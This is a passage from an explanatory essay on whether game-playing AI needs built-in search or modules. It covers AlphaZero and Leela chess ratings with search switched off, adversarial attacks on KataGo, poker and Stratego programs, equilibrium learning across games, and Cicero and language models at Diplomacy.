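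Newell, Shaw and Simon had inferred what chess requires from how people play it. People use judgement and imagination because they can't examine millions of positions a second the way Deep Blue could. Chessprogramming Wiki quotes a later observation by John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that chess programs capture some human abilities but depend on the limited effective branching of the tree of moves. Researchers had also expected the techniques that solved chess to be useful for real-world problems, but Schaul and colleagues report that they were not.

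After Deep Blue's victory, nearly all commentators concluded that chess had never needed intelligence, since a simple search and a large database had been enough. Schaul and colleagues see this as moving the goalposts, and it partly was. But the commentators were right that chess does not require general intelligence, because Deep Blue won without it.

The precedent is strong evidence against claims that any one game with fixed rules needs general intelligence, because programmers who know the game in advance can spend years looking for a shortcut. It is weaker evidence against the claim that playing games in general needs it. If the program doesn't know the games beforehand, it has to find the shortcuts itself in the time the test allows, and finding them may be a large part of what people mean by intelligence. AlphaZero falls in between. The same method learned chess, Go and the Japanese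 game shogi, but its developers trained a separate network for each game and supplied the rules.

A set of games can look more varied than it is. The games in the Stanford competition look very different to people, yet the same tree search can run on all of them. Lehman and Miikkulainen believe that a large and diverse enough set would defeat any brute-force or hand-written method. They may well be right, but Newell, Shaw and Simon were similarly confident in chess as a test. Lehman and Miikkulainen also advise organisers to put the purpose of the test above its exact rules, and to adjust it if programs pass by narrow means. This protects against another case like Deep Blue, but organisers might use it to explain away every success. Fixing the class of games before anyone competes would reduce that risk.

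### Hardness and design

If playing any human game well is as hard as general intelligence, a system that learned to do it would have the means to do everything else people can do. But it wouldn't necessarily need a tree search or a separate component for reasoning about opponents. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence places no limits on how an agent works inside, and they would accept even an enormous table of stored answers if it scored well. Both a general network and a system full of dedicated modules would gain strategic skill if they acquired general intelligence.

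The limit on how many steps a transformer can take in one pass is relevant to design because it concerns how a particular kind of network computes. The claim that general strategic play is as hard as general intelligence does not describe how any network computes, so it does not show that dedicated modules are necessary. Even if strategic skill comes only with general intelligence, a general network might still be able to learn it. Showing that modules are necessary takes a different kind of evidence, such as how well a strong program plays without its module.

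## Chess and Go programs with search removed

The most direct way to find out how much a strong program needs search is to switch it off and let the network choose the moves. This is easy to do with AlphaZero and the programs modelled on it. But search also generates the network's training examples, as Plaat points out, so the network keeps everything it learned from search even when search is switched off during play.

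### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero begins with a network full of random numbers, so its first guesses about moves are worthless. It plays games against itself and runs a search before every move. The search builds a tree by adding one position at a time. For each addition it starts at the current position and walks down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score on this formula:

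Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines already tried through that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and c is a constant set by the programmers. The second term favours moves with a high P that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

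Suppose the search has made 100 visits, 79 of them to move A and 19 to move B. The network gave A a probability of 60% and B 10%, but A's average result so far is 0.1 and B's is 0.3. With c set to 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.175, and B scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/20 = 0.35. The next visit goes to B, and B will keep catching up to A in visits unless its results get worse.

When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the average value of every move along the path. Older versions of MCTS evaluated a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game. Plaat remarks that "Monte Carlo" is now a misnomer because a network has replaced these random playouts.

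After a few hundred visits, AlphaZero plays a move that the search visited often and records each move's share of the visits. B's share could be 70%, although the network had given it 10%. Training then moves the network's policy output towards the recorded shares and its value output towards the result of the game. The next games use the improved network, so the search starts from better guesses and can find better moves again.

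This is amortised planning repeated many times, with each version of the network trained on the previous version's search results. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that the loop works only if the search sometimes gives a different result from the network alone. A search so short that it mostly repeats the network's first choice can produce many positions but improve the policy very little.

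### Switching the search off

Ruoss and colleagues entered three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in a tournament. The first plays the move that the policy network rates highest. The second uses the value network to score the position after every legal move, then plays the move with the best score. The third is the full program, which runs a search of 400 visits before each move. The tournament also included their own large transformer and Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate. They also tested every player on 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was correct.

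| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400-visit search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400-visit search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
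| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

A player who is d points ahead on the Elo scale has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. AlphaZero with search is rated 693 points above its policy network alone, so it should score about 98% against it. Leela's gap is 566 points, which gives an expected score of about 96%. Against opponents that choose moves with the value network instead, AlphaZero should score about 94% and Leela about 93%.

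Those are heavy defeats, but the winners play far better than nearly all people. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a bot using only Leela's policy network reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess, clearly below the best people but far above most amateurs.

How much skill remains without search also depends heavily on the network. Leela's policy network is rated 515 points higher than AlphaZero's, although both were trained in the same kind of loop. So it is risky to treat AlphaZero's 98% as a measure of what networks in general can't do.

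The gap would also be wider with more search, since 400 visits is not many. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on an April 2026 list of chess engines. The searchless ratings come from a different pool, so subtracting them from these would be meaningless.

### A network taught by Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks to play without search, whereas the developers of AlphaZero and Leela trained theirs mainly to guide one. They took positions from 10 million games and gave the chess engine Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Producing all 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The largest network, which scores each legal move, has 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. It learned to predict which of 128 equal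 bands each Stockfish estimate fell into.

The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles start from a position in the training data, so memorization can't explain how well it plays. But Stockfish rates 412 points higher when it has the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had when it labeled the training data, which gives it an expected score of about 91% against the network.

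Larger networks came closer to the strength of their teacher, Stockfish. A network with 9 million parameters was rated 2025, one with 136 million was rated 2259, and the largest was rated 2299. Ratings rose by about 60 points per doubling in size at first and by 40 in the last doubling, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the gains were shrinking. At 40 points per doubling, the largest network would need about ten more doublings to match Stockfish, which would make it roughly a thousand times larger, and it might not keep improving at that pace.

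If a shortage of sequential steps were the main problem, more layers should help. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters the same. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles with two layers and 79.5% with eight, but adding more layers brought little further gain, with 81.3% solved at 16 layers and 79.5% at 32. The test doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because fitting more layers into the same number of parameters makes each layer narrower. The results were also noisy, and four layers did worse than two.

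The largest network's Lichess rating is 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. The first is that every forced win in the training data has a score of 100%, so the network doesn't learn to favor a checkmate in three moves over one in five. It may switch between winning plans until it loses its advantage. People usually resign before that can happen, but programs keep playing.

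To limit this problem, Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for positions in which the network scores its top five moves above 99%. The program then compares these scores with Stockfish's evaluation and, if the two agree, plays whichever of the five moves Stockfish ranks highest. This exception is small, but it means the player sometimes relies on search to finish games the network has nearly won.

The second possible reason is that people and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may have diverged. Ratings also depend on the conditions of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) ran a Leela network on Lichess that was slightly larger than the one used by the bot rated above 2600. This larger network picked its first five moves partly at random and reached only 2099 in blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game.

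The third reason is that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people do. A chess master who reviewed some of its games noticed such mistakes. The theory of shallow networks also suggests that tactics would be a weakness, though one master's review of a few games is weak evidence.

Ruoss and colleagues call a blitz rating of 2895 grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the term "grandmaster" for any searchless network. They are right to be careful, because the evidence from games against people is limited to online blitz and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow speeds of serious tournaments. Blitz favors the networks because a person plays better with two hours than with three minutes, while a network that answers in one pass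 gains nothing from the extra time.

### Newer networks

Searchless play has improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with 191 million parameters, trained for Leela. On a scale that fixes the older transformer at 2299, the new one is rated 2374 when its policy output picks the move and 2466 when its value output scores every legal move. The policy version needs about one fifty-sixth of the older network's computation per move. The value version's rating is close to the 2470 of AlphaZero with search, but the comparison is rough because the ratings come from separate tournaments.

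Much of the gain seems to come from a design that suits the chessboard. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and one component adjusts how strongly the squares influence each other based on the position. It can link squares that are a rook's move apart, or give more weight to king moves late in the game. In small networks, this component added 83 points over the simplest alternative. The component is specific to chess, but it doesn't plan or model the opponent, so it is not a dedicated module in the sense used here.

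A better network also improves the full program. Monroe and colleagues compared their network with an older Leela network of similar size. Without search, the new network was ahead by 278 rating points on policy and 298 on value, but with search its lead was a little over 100. Search therefore makes up for some of a weaker network's errors, and the gap between playing with and without search seems to narrow as the network improves. Part of this narrowing may be due to how ratings work, because very strong engines draw so often that the differences between their ratings shrink.

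An even newer Leela network, BT5, has 240 million parameters. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe its play without search as near-superhuman. They rate it above Queen, the language model they built on top of it. Queen's rating is 2697, close to the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating of 2730.

These networks still miss moves that a search would find. Miłosz and colleagues tested the 191-million-parameter network on positions with a forced checkmate, and counted a position as solved only if every move the network played kept the forced mate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

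Longer mates also give the network more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the decline. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the rest of the solution is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds the first move about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four, 94% for mates in three and 99% for mates in two. These figures are only estimates, because the puzzles at each length are different. They still fit the prediction that a searchless network should fail mainly where the result depends on a long, exact sequence.

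When the network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. A search that only compared the top two moves could correct many of these errors, which helps explain why a few hundred visits add so much strength. Not every miss comes from too little calculation. Sandmann and colleagues found that a Leela network sometimes finds the right move in a middle layer but outputs a different one.

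Puzzle scores can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of the network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. Most positions in a game are not puzzles, and a player who looks for a brilliant tactic on every move will often damage a good position.

### Search as a teacher

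All these experiments remove search during play but still rely on it in training. Monroe and colleagues, for example, trained on games in which an earlier version of Leela searched 600 positions before each move. In early tests, it made almost no difference whether the version that produced the games used a convolutional network or a transformer. They concluded that the strength of the program producing the games matters far more than its type of network.

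Learning from search can also handicap a network that will play without it. A sharp line may be best for a player who can calculate at every later move but bad for one who can't. The searchless player will also reach positions that rarely occur in a stronger player's games. To correct for both problems, Miłosz and colleagues trained the 191-million-parameter network further through self-play without search, rewarding it for game results.

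The best version gained about 17 points, which gives an expected score of just over 52% against the original. Some of that gain may be luck, because this was the best of many runs. The extra training lasted only 2,000 steps, so the result doesn't show how much such training could improve the network. It also started from a network already trained using search. Testing whether search is necessary in training would require starting with a random network and never using search.

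Jones (2021) provides better evidence on how far training can replace search during play. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board made of hexagons. Programs trained with ten times more computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. This trade-off held until the search was reduced to a single position, which amounts to playing from the network alone.

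If training could replace search in chess at the same rate as in Hex, replacing a 400-visit search would take about 160 times as much training. That is a large increase but a possible one, which supports the view that the gap closes as training grows. Nobody has shown that the Hex figures apply to chess, though, and Jones used small boards. Jones also found that the strength a program can reach with a fixed amount of computation falls predictably as the board gets larger.

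*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago, as in Hex, rise in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in training. But Jones's programs searched 64 positions for every training move, so much of the extra training was extra search done in advance, with its results stored in the network.

### Beating KataGo

A rating measures how well a program plays against its usual opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, against an opponent that sought out its weaknesses.

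KataGo learns through AlphaZero's training loop, with some extra help from its programmers. One of the network's inputs marks stones that a player can capture in a ladder, a forced chase that may run across the board. Networks tend to handle such long, exact sequences poorly. Hand-written code computes this input by looking ahead, so the network receives the result of some look-ahead even when KataGo's search is off. With search off and this input available, KataGo is about as strong as one of Europe's top hundred players.

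Wang and colleagues trained an adversary through thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary used its own tree search, modified to predict KataGo's moves with KataGo's network, which gave it a good model of this particular opponent.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. But a new adversary trained against the patched program exposed a more serious weakness.

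The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost most games. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 96% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person in ordinary games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72% of 50 at ten million. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

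A search that followed every line would find the capture. MCTS, however, uses the network to choose which lines to follow and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network evaluates the ring as safe with high confidence, MCTS mostly explores other lines. This carries the network's blind spot into the search module, and also into training, because the same kind of search produces the training examples.

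In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo is far from one, even though it beats every professional. Its network learned a method for judging whether stones were safe, which worked for nearly every shape in its own games but not for rings of stones, even though the same principles of capture apply to them.

KataGo's developer suspected that its convolutional layers caused the weakness, because they might have learned to judge safety from small neighbourhoods of the board. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, whose layers can connect distant points directly. With a large search, the program played at roughly the level of top professionals. A retrained adversary used the same basic trick to beat it in 78% of games when the program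 examined 65,536 positions per move.

That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself will rarely encounter a ring, because neither side has learned to exploit one. The small transformers that failed to find long routes through graphs had a similar problem, since their training seldom required long routes.

If missing examples are the cause, adding them should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. KataGo continued to train on ring positions, but new adversaries still beat its December 2023 version in 65% of games at that setting, and its May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

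Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, the final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but 4% when it searched 4,096.

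Extra search defeats some of these attacks and only weakens others. Training on examples of an attack fixes that exact version, but not versions that look nearly identical to a person. One member of Wang's team, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

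These tests only cover KataGo versions up to May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat. The attacks took more compute as the defences improved. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider set of attacks, or using training methods designed to approach an equilibrium.

KataGo is difficult to explain both for people who think a general network can learn strategic reasoning and for people who think built-in search is the answer. Its extensive training produced a rule that fails on rings, and a search of ten million positions didn't correct the failure.

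### Whether tree search counts as built-in

Marcus counts tree search as built-in structure, but Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), classed search as a general method in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that building in human knowledge of a subject helps for a while, but eventually loses to general methods that improve as computers get faster, namely learning and search. He saw both Deep Blue and AlphaGo as victories for general methods over human expertise.

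Marcus and Sutton agree that AlphaZero used search and that the search mattered, but they disagree about how to classify it. Marcus emphasizes that programmers supplied the search, while Sutton emphasizes that it contains no opening theory and no built-in judgments about which chess positions are good.

Sutton is right that tree search is far more general than a list of chess principles, but it is still a dedicated module, one that works for a family of games. AlphaZero's form of it assumes that players take turns, one side's gain is the other's loss, nothing is hidden and the program can simulate the rules exactly. These assumptions hold for chess, Go and Hex, but most of them fail in a negotiation.

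Sutton's essay recommends search, so it offers little support for the view that a network can do without it. Defending that view requires going further than Sutton and arguing that a network can learn what search would find. The chess ratings partly support this argument, since networks have learned much of what search finds but still fall short of it.

Sutton's argument counts more directly against the component that fits Leela's transformer to the chessboard. If he is right, the component's advantage should shrink as networks grow and learn the board's geometry from training. Monroe and colleagues measured its effect on playing strength only in networks of about 4 million parameters, so how much of the 83-point gain would remain at full size is unclear.

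## Hidden information, several players and negotiation

A search in chess or Go can work out how good a move is from the position alone. This doesn't work in a hidden-information game, where players don't see everything that matters, because the value of a move depends on what the other player believes. Those beliefs depend on how the mover would have acted with different cards or pieces. Good play may also require choosing at random, as it did at the three bridges.

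### A small bluffing game

Suppose Ann and Ben each put $1 in a pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and only she sees it. She can show it immediately, which wins her the pot if the card is high and loses it if the card is low, or she can bet another $1. If she bets, Ben can fold, which gives Ann the pot, or call by adding $1, in which case Ann wins with a high card and Ben wins if it is low.

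Ann should always bet a high card, since betting never earns her less than showing it. The hard decision is whether to bluff by betting a low one. Her average winnings per hand are:

| | Ben always calls | Ben always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always bluffs | $0 | $1 |
| Ann never bluffs | $0.50 | $0 |

Ben can keep Ann to breaking even by folding to every bet if she never bluffs, or by calling every bet if she always does. But if she bluffs with a third of her low cards, a quarter of her bets are bluffs, and Ben loses an average of $1 per bet whether he calls or folds. Ann then wins an average of 33 cents a hand. Ben can prevent her from winning more than that by calling two-thirds of her bets.

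The value of a bluff depends on how often the opponent calls. It earns Ann $1 if Ben always folds and costs her $2 if he always calls. A program that guessed the hidden card and ran an ordinary tree search on each guess would never bluff, because in a tree where both players can see the card, Ben always calls when Ann bets with a low one. To value a bluff correctly, a search has to account for all of Ann's possible cards together, along with how often she would bet each of them.

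A policy network's output suits such games because a program can draw its action from the network's probabilities, but the network still has to learn the right probabilities.

### Poker

The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em computed these probabilities with an equilibrium solver. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which won a two-player match in 2017, and Pluribus, which won at six-player tables in 2019. Their solvers use counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself and keeps a running total, for each decision, of how much more each alternative would have earned. It chooses the alternatives with larger totals more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. Both programs worked out a rough strategy for the whole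 game in advance, then searched during play to refine the part they had reached.

Neither program used a neural network, so they show that designed modules are enough for poker but are not evidence of what a network could learn. ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, combined designed modules with a neural network. It uses a list of probabilities for every hand each player might hold, instead of a position. A value network evaluates these lists, and a solver looks a few moves ahead from the current one.

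Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Listing every possible hand is manageable in Texas hold'em, where a player can hold only 1,326 different hands, but in the board game Stratego each side can arrange its pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

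Researchers also believed for years that networks needed a training procedure designed to find an equilibrium. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) reported that common learning methods failed to settle on a strategy in Leduc poker, a small version of poker. A method based on fictitious play, in which each player learns to beat the average of the other's past strategies, came close to an equilibrium. In Ann and Ben's game, simpler methods can lead the players in circles. If Ann bluffs a lot, Ben learns to call. Ann then learns to stop bluffing, Ben learns to fold, and Ann starts bluffing again.

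Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested that belief. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when it has led to good results, and people use them for tasks with no opponent at all. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that these methods had failed only because nobody had tuned them properly. In one of them, magnetic mirror descent, each update chooses the policy π that maximizes

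E[q(A)] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_old)

Here q(A) is the value of an action, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term favours actions that earn more. The second keeps the policy close to a fixed reference ρ, such as choosing at random, which stops it from becoming too predictable. The third limits how far the policy can move from the old one in a single update. Together, the three terms damp the kind of cycle that Ann and Ben fell into.

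The comparison covered seven training methods and five games: a dice game and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough for a computer to calculate exactly how much a worst-case opponent would win, a measure called exploitability. In the bluffing game, a player who never bluffs but otherwise plays perfectly would lose about 17 cents a hand to such an opponent if they alternated roles. Over 7,000 training runs, the methods with special equilibrium procedures never outperformed the generic ones and mostly did worse. Magnetic mirror descent was itself designed with equilibria in mind, but PPO, a standard method that wasn't, did about as well.

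Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games resemble each other, that they tested only one version of each older approach, and that all the methods still seemed to be improving when training stopped. None of the trained players used search. So the study is good evidence that training doesn't require an equilibrium solver, but it doesn't show that a network alone could beat Libratus.

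### Stratego with and without search

Networks had already done well without search in much larger games with hidden information. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game. Neither ran a tree search while playing. But AlphaStar's training had a designed structure, and Rudolph and colleagues list it among the variants of fictitious play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that most decisions in these video games are quick and instinctive, while Stratego rewards slow deliberation.

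In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game through self-play. It used no search, because DeepMind considered tree search unable to handle so much hidden information. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

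Sokota and colleagues think this result overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents didn't know they were playing a program whose fixed strategy they could probe for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

Their own program, Ataraxos, was the first to beat the best people. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Ataraxos's networks trained on 163 million self-play games, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash. The training cost less than $8,000, rather than several million.

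Ataraxos has one network for arranging the pieces and another for choosing moves and estimating the result. A third, the belief network, learned from self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the search uses the belief network to sample complete boards consistent with the game so far. It tries each candidate move on these boards and plays on for up to 40 plies, with the move network choosing for both sides, then averages the estimated results. Finally, it applies one more training-style update to the move probabilities for this decision only, and samples its move from them. The search doesn't have to list every possible arrangement, so it avoids the computation that rules out poker-style methods.

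Sokota and colleagues also measured versions with parts changed or removed:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2095 |
| Short search: 200 continuations, 10 plies deep | 2169 |
| Full search: 1,000 continuations, 40 plies deep | 2218 |
| Full search, guessing hidden pieces as if the opponent played at random | 2148 |
| Full search, with no penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

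Search adds 123 rating points, which gives an expected score of about 67% against the network alone. That is much less than the 500 or more it added to the policy networks of Leela and AlphaZero in chess. The comparison is loose because even a much stronger player loses some games of Stratego, and Sokota and colleagues warn that random play can shrink the margins between players. More than half of the 123-point gain disappears without the learned beliefs, though the margins of error on those two ratings overlap.

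Search can also do harm, as the last row shows. Without the penalty, Ataraxos chooses its moves almost entirely by search and plays far worse than the network alone. Sokota and colleagues explain that such a search exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. With the penalty, search helps because it makes only small corrections to a policy that is already good.

The policy network was first tested without search in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, because the belief network was not ready. In three 50-game series, it beat the players ranked fourth and third in the world by 29 wins to 17 and 36 to 12, and top-ranked Niemeijer by 26 to 21. With search, Ataraxos then beat Niemeijer by 31 to 14, even though he had had 50 games to study its style. Together, the three series without search are strong evidence that a network can match or beat top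 players at a bluffing game without searching during play, though the 26–21 result alone could easily be luck. The same approach produced a network for the Chinese card game *dou dizhu* that, without search, beat the previous best programs.

In full Stratego, Niemeijer played only the version of Ataraxos with search. It scored 85%, counting draws as half, which is equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Subtracting the 123 points that search adds would leave the network alone with a score of about 74%. This is a rough estimate from 20 games, but it suggests that the network would also have won without search, though by a smaller margin.

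The network did have other help, because its inputs include hand-coded records of which pieces have threatened, evaded or protected which others, and the probability of each rank for each hidden piece, calculated as if the opponent had played at random. Programmers who knew Stratego chose these as clues to what the opponent is hiding. As with the ladder input in KataGo, hand-written code does part of the reasoning before the network starts. Twenty games against one person also don't rule out a hidden weakness, since the adversary that beat KataGo needed thousands of games to find one.

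### Learning equilibrium play across many games

DeepNash and Ataraxos each learned equilibrium-like play for one game at a time. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2025) asked whether networks could learn it for games they had never seen. They used games like the table for Ann and Ben, in which each player chooses one action and the table gives the payoffs. Two networks, one for each player, trained on about a billion random tables, almost certainly never seeing the same one twice. For each table, each network output a probability for each of its actions. Training adjusted each network to reduce its regret, without using correct answers from a solver. Regret is how much more the network could have earned with its best action against what the other network did.

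Condorelli and Furlan tested the networks on about 131,000 new games. For each game, they measured the larger of the two players' regrets as a share of the gap between that player's best and worst payoffs. This share is zero at an equilibrium.

| Actions per player | Trained networks | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.259 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The networks did worst in games where equilibrium requires randomising, as it does for Ann and Ben. With three actions, their average regret was 0.034 in games whose only equilibrium is random and 0.006 in games whose only equilibrium is non-random. The complexity results would lead one to expect this gap, because finding a non-random equilibrium only requires comparing payoffs, while finding a random one requires solving equations. In Matching Pennies, where each player should choose heads half the time, the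 trained network still came close, choosing its two actions 51% and 49% of the time.

This is some of the best evidence that a general network can learn a strategic skill that isn't tied to one game. But the payoff tables are tiny, the networks see every payoff, and the games have no sequence of moves. Training was also made easier by letting each network learn from the other's exact probabilities. When each network saw only the action the other had drawn, one version of the training did not converge, and it did worse than choosing at random in games that require randomising.

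Some payoff tables have more than one equilibrium, as when two drivers can both keep left or both keep right. With two actions, the networks nearly always settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. They developed this convention by training together, so they might still fail to coordinate with a person who had learned a different one.

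### Cicero at Diplomacy

Conventions matter even more in Diplomacy. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and an attack usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. So players need each other's help, but their promises are not binding.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain why self-play isn't enough in Diplomacy. In theory, self-play can find an unbeatable strategy in a game like chess, but when players can form alliances, no amount of computation guarantees a strategy that works with people. One self-play program was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, even when players couldn't talk, because it didn't behave as human allies expected. The program lacked knowledge of human habits, which a network can learn from records of human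 games, so its failure alone is not an argument for a dedicated module.

Meta's Cicero uses both human data and modules. It first predicts what every player is likely to do, given the map and the conversations so far. A planning procedure then adjusts these predictions for how strong each action would be and picks Cicero's best response. This procedure relies on value and policy networks trained through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

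The plan then becomes an intent, a set of actions for Cicero and the player it is talking to. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model turns the intent into a message. For instance, if the plan is to take Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message may be a request for Italy's support there. To teach the model to link intents to messages, the researchers trained it on the messages from about 40,000 human games, after a separate network had labelled each message with the actions it implied. Filters then block messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would be strategically unwise, such as one that reveals a planned attack. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message.

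Raters judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan and 37% to be of high quality, compared with 76% and 21% for a language model that received neither the intent nor the state of the game. The intents therefore improved the messages, at least for a model of that size.

Cicero entered 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

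Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis took this as support for designed structure. They pointed out that Cicero was an elaborate system rather than one large network, and that people had carefully shaped its parts and training data for Diplomacy. It is fair to say that in 2022 nobody had reached this level with a language model alone. But only the complete system played in the league, so we can't tell from the result which parts were necessary, or whether a much larger language model would need them.

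It also isn't clear how much Cicero's messages contributed to its wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), they found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. If so, its wins came mostly from the planning module and the networks that guide it. This supports Marcus and Davis's case on planning but makes Cicero a weaker example of a machine that wins by negotiating.

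### Unmodified language models at Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues used none of Cicero's machinery. They gave ordinary language models, with no training for Diplomacy, a written description of the game and let them negotiate and issue orders. A harness is the software around a model that sets what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. Theirs kept a diary for the model, listed every legal move, and calculated the nearest enemy units and the shortest paths to them. Those calculations gave the model a small amount of hand-written planning help, but it still had to choose the moves.

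Each of the 12 models in the ranking played France in 20 games. The same fairly small model, with 24 billion parameters, controlled the other six countries. The score adds the years France survives, the supply centres it holds at the end, and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. Years appear to count from 1900, so surviving until the games stopped in 1925 would be worth 25 points. If so, the weakest model finished with little more than the three centres France starts with, while o3 conquered much of the board.

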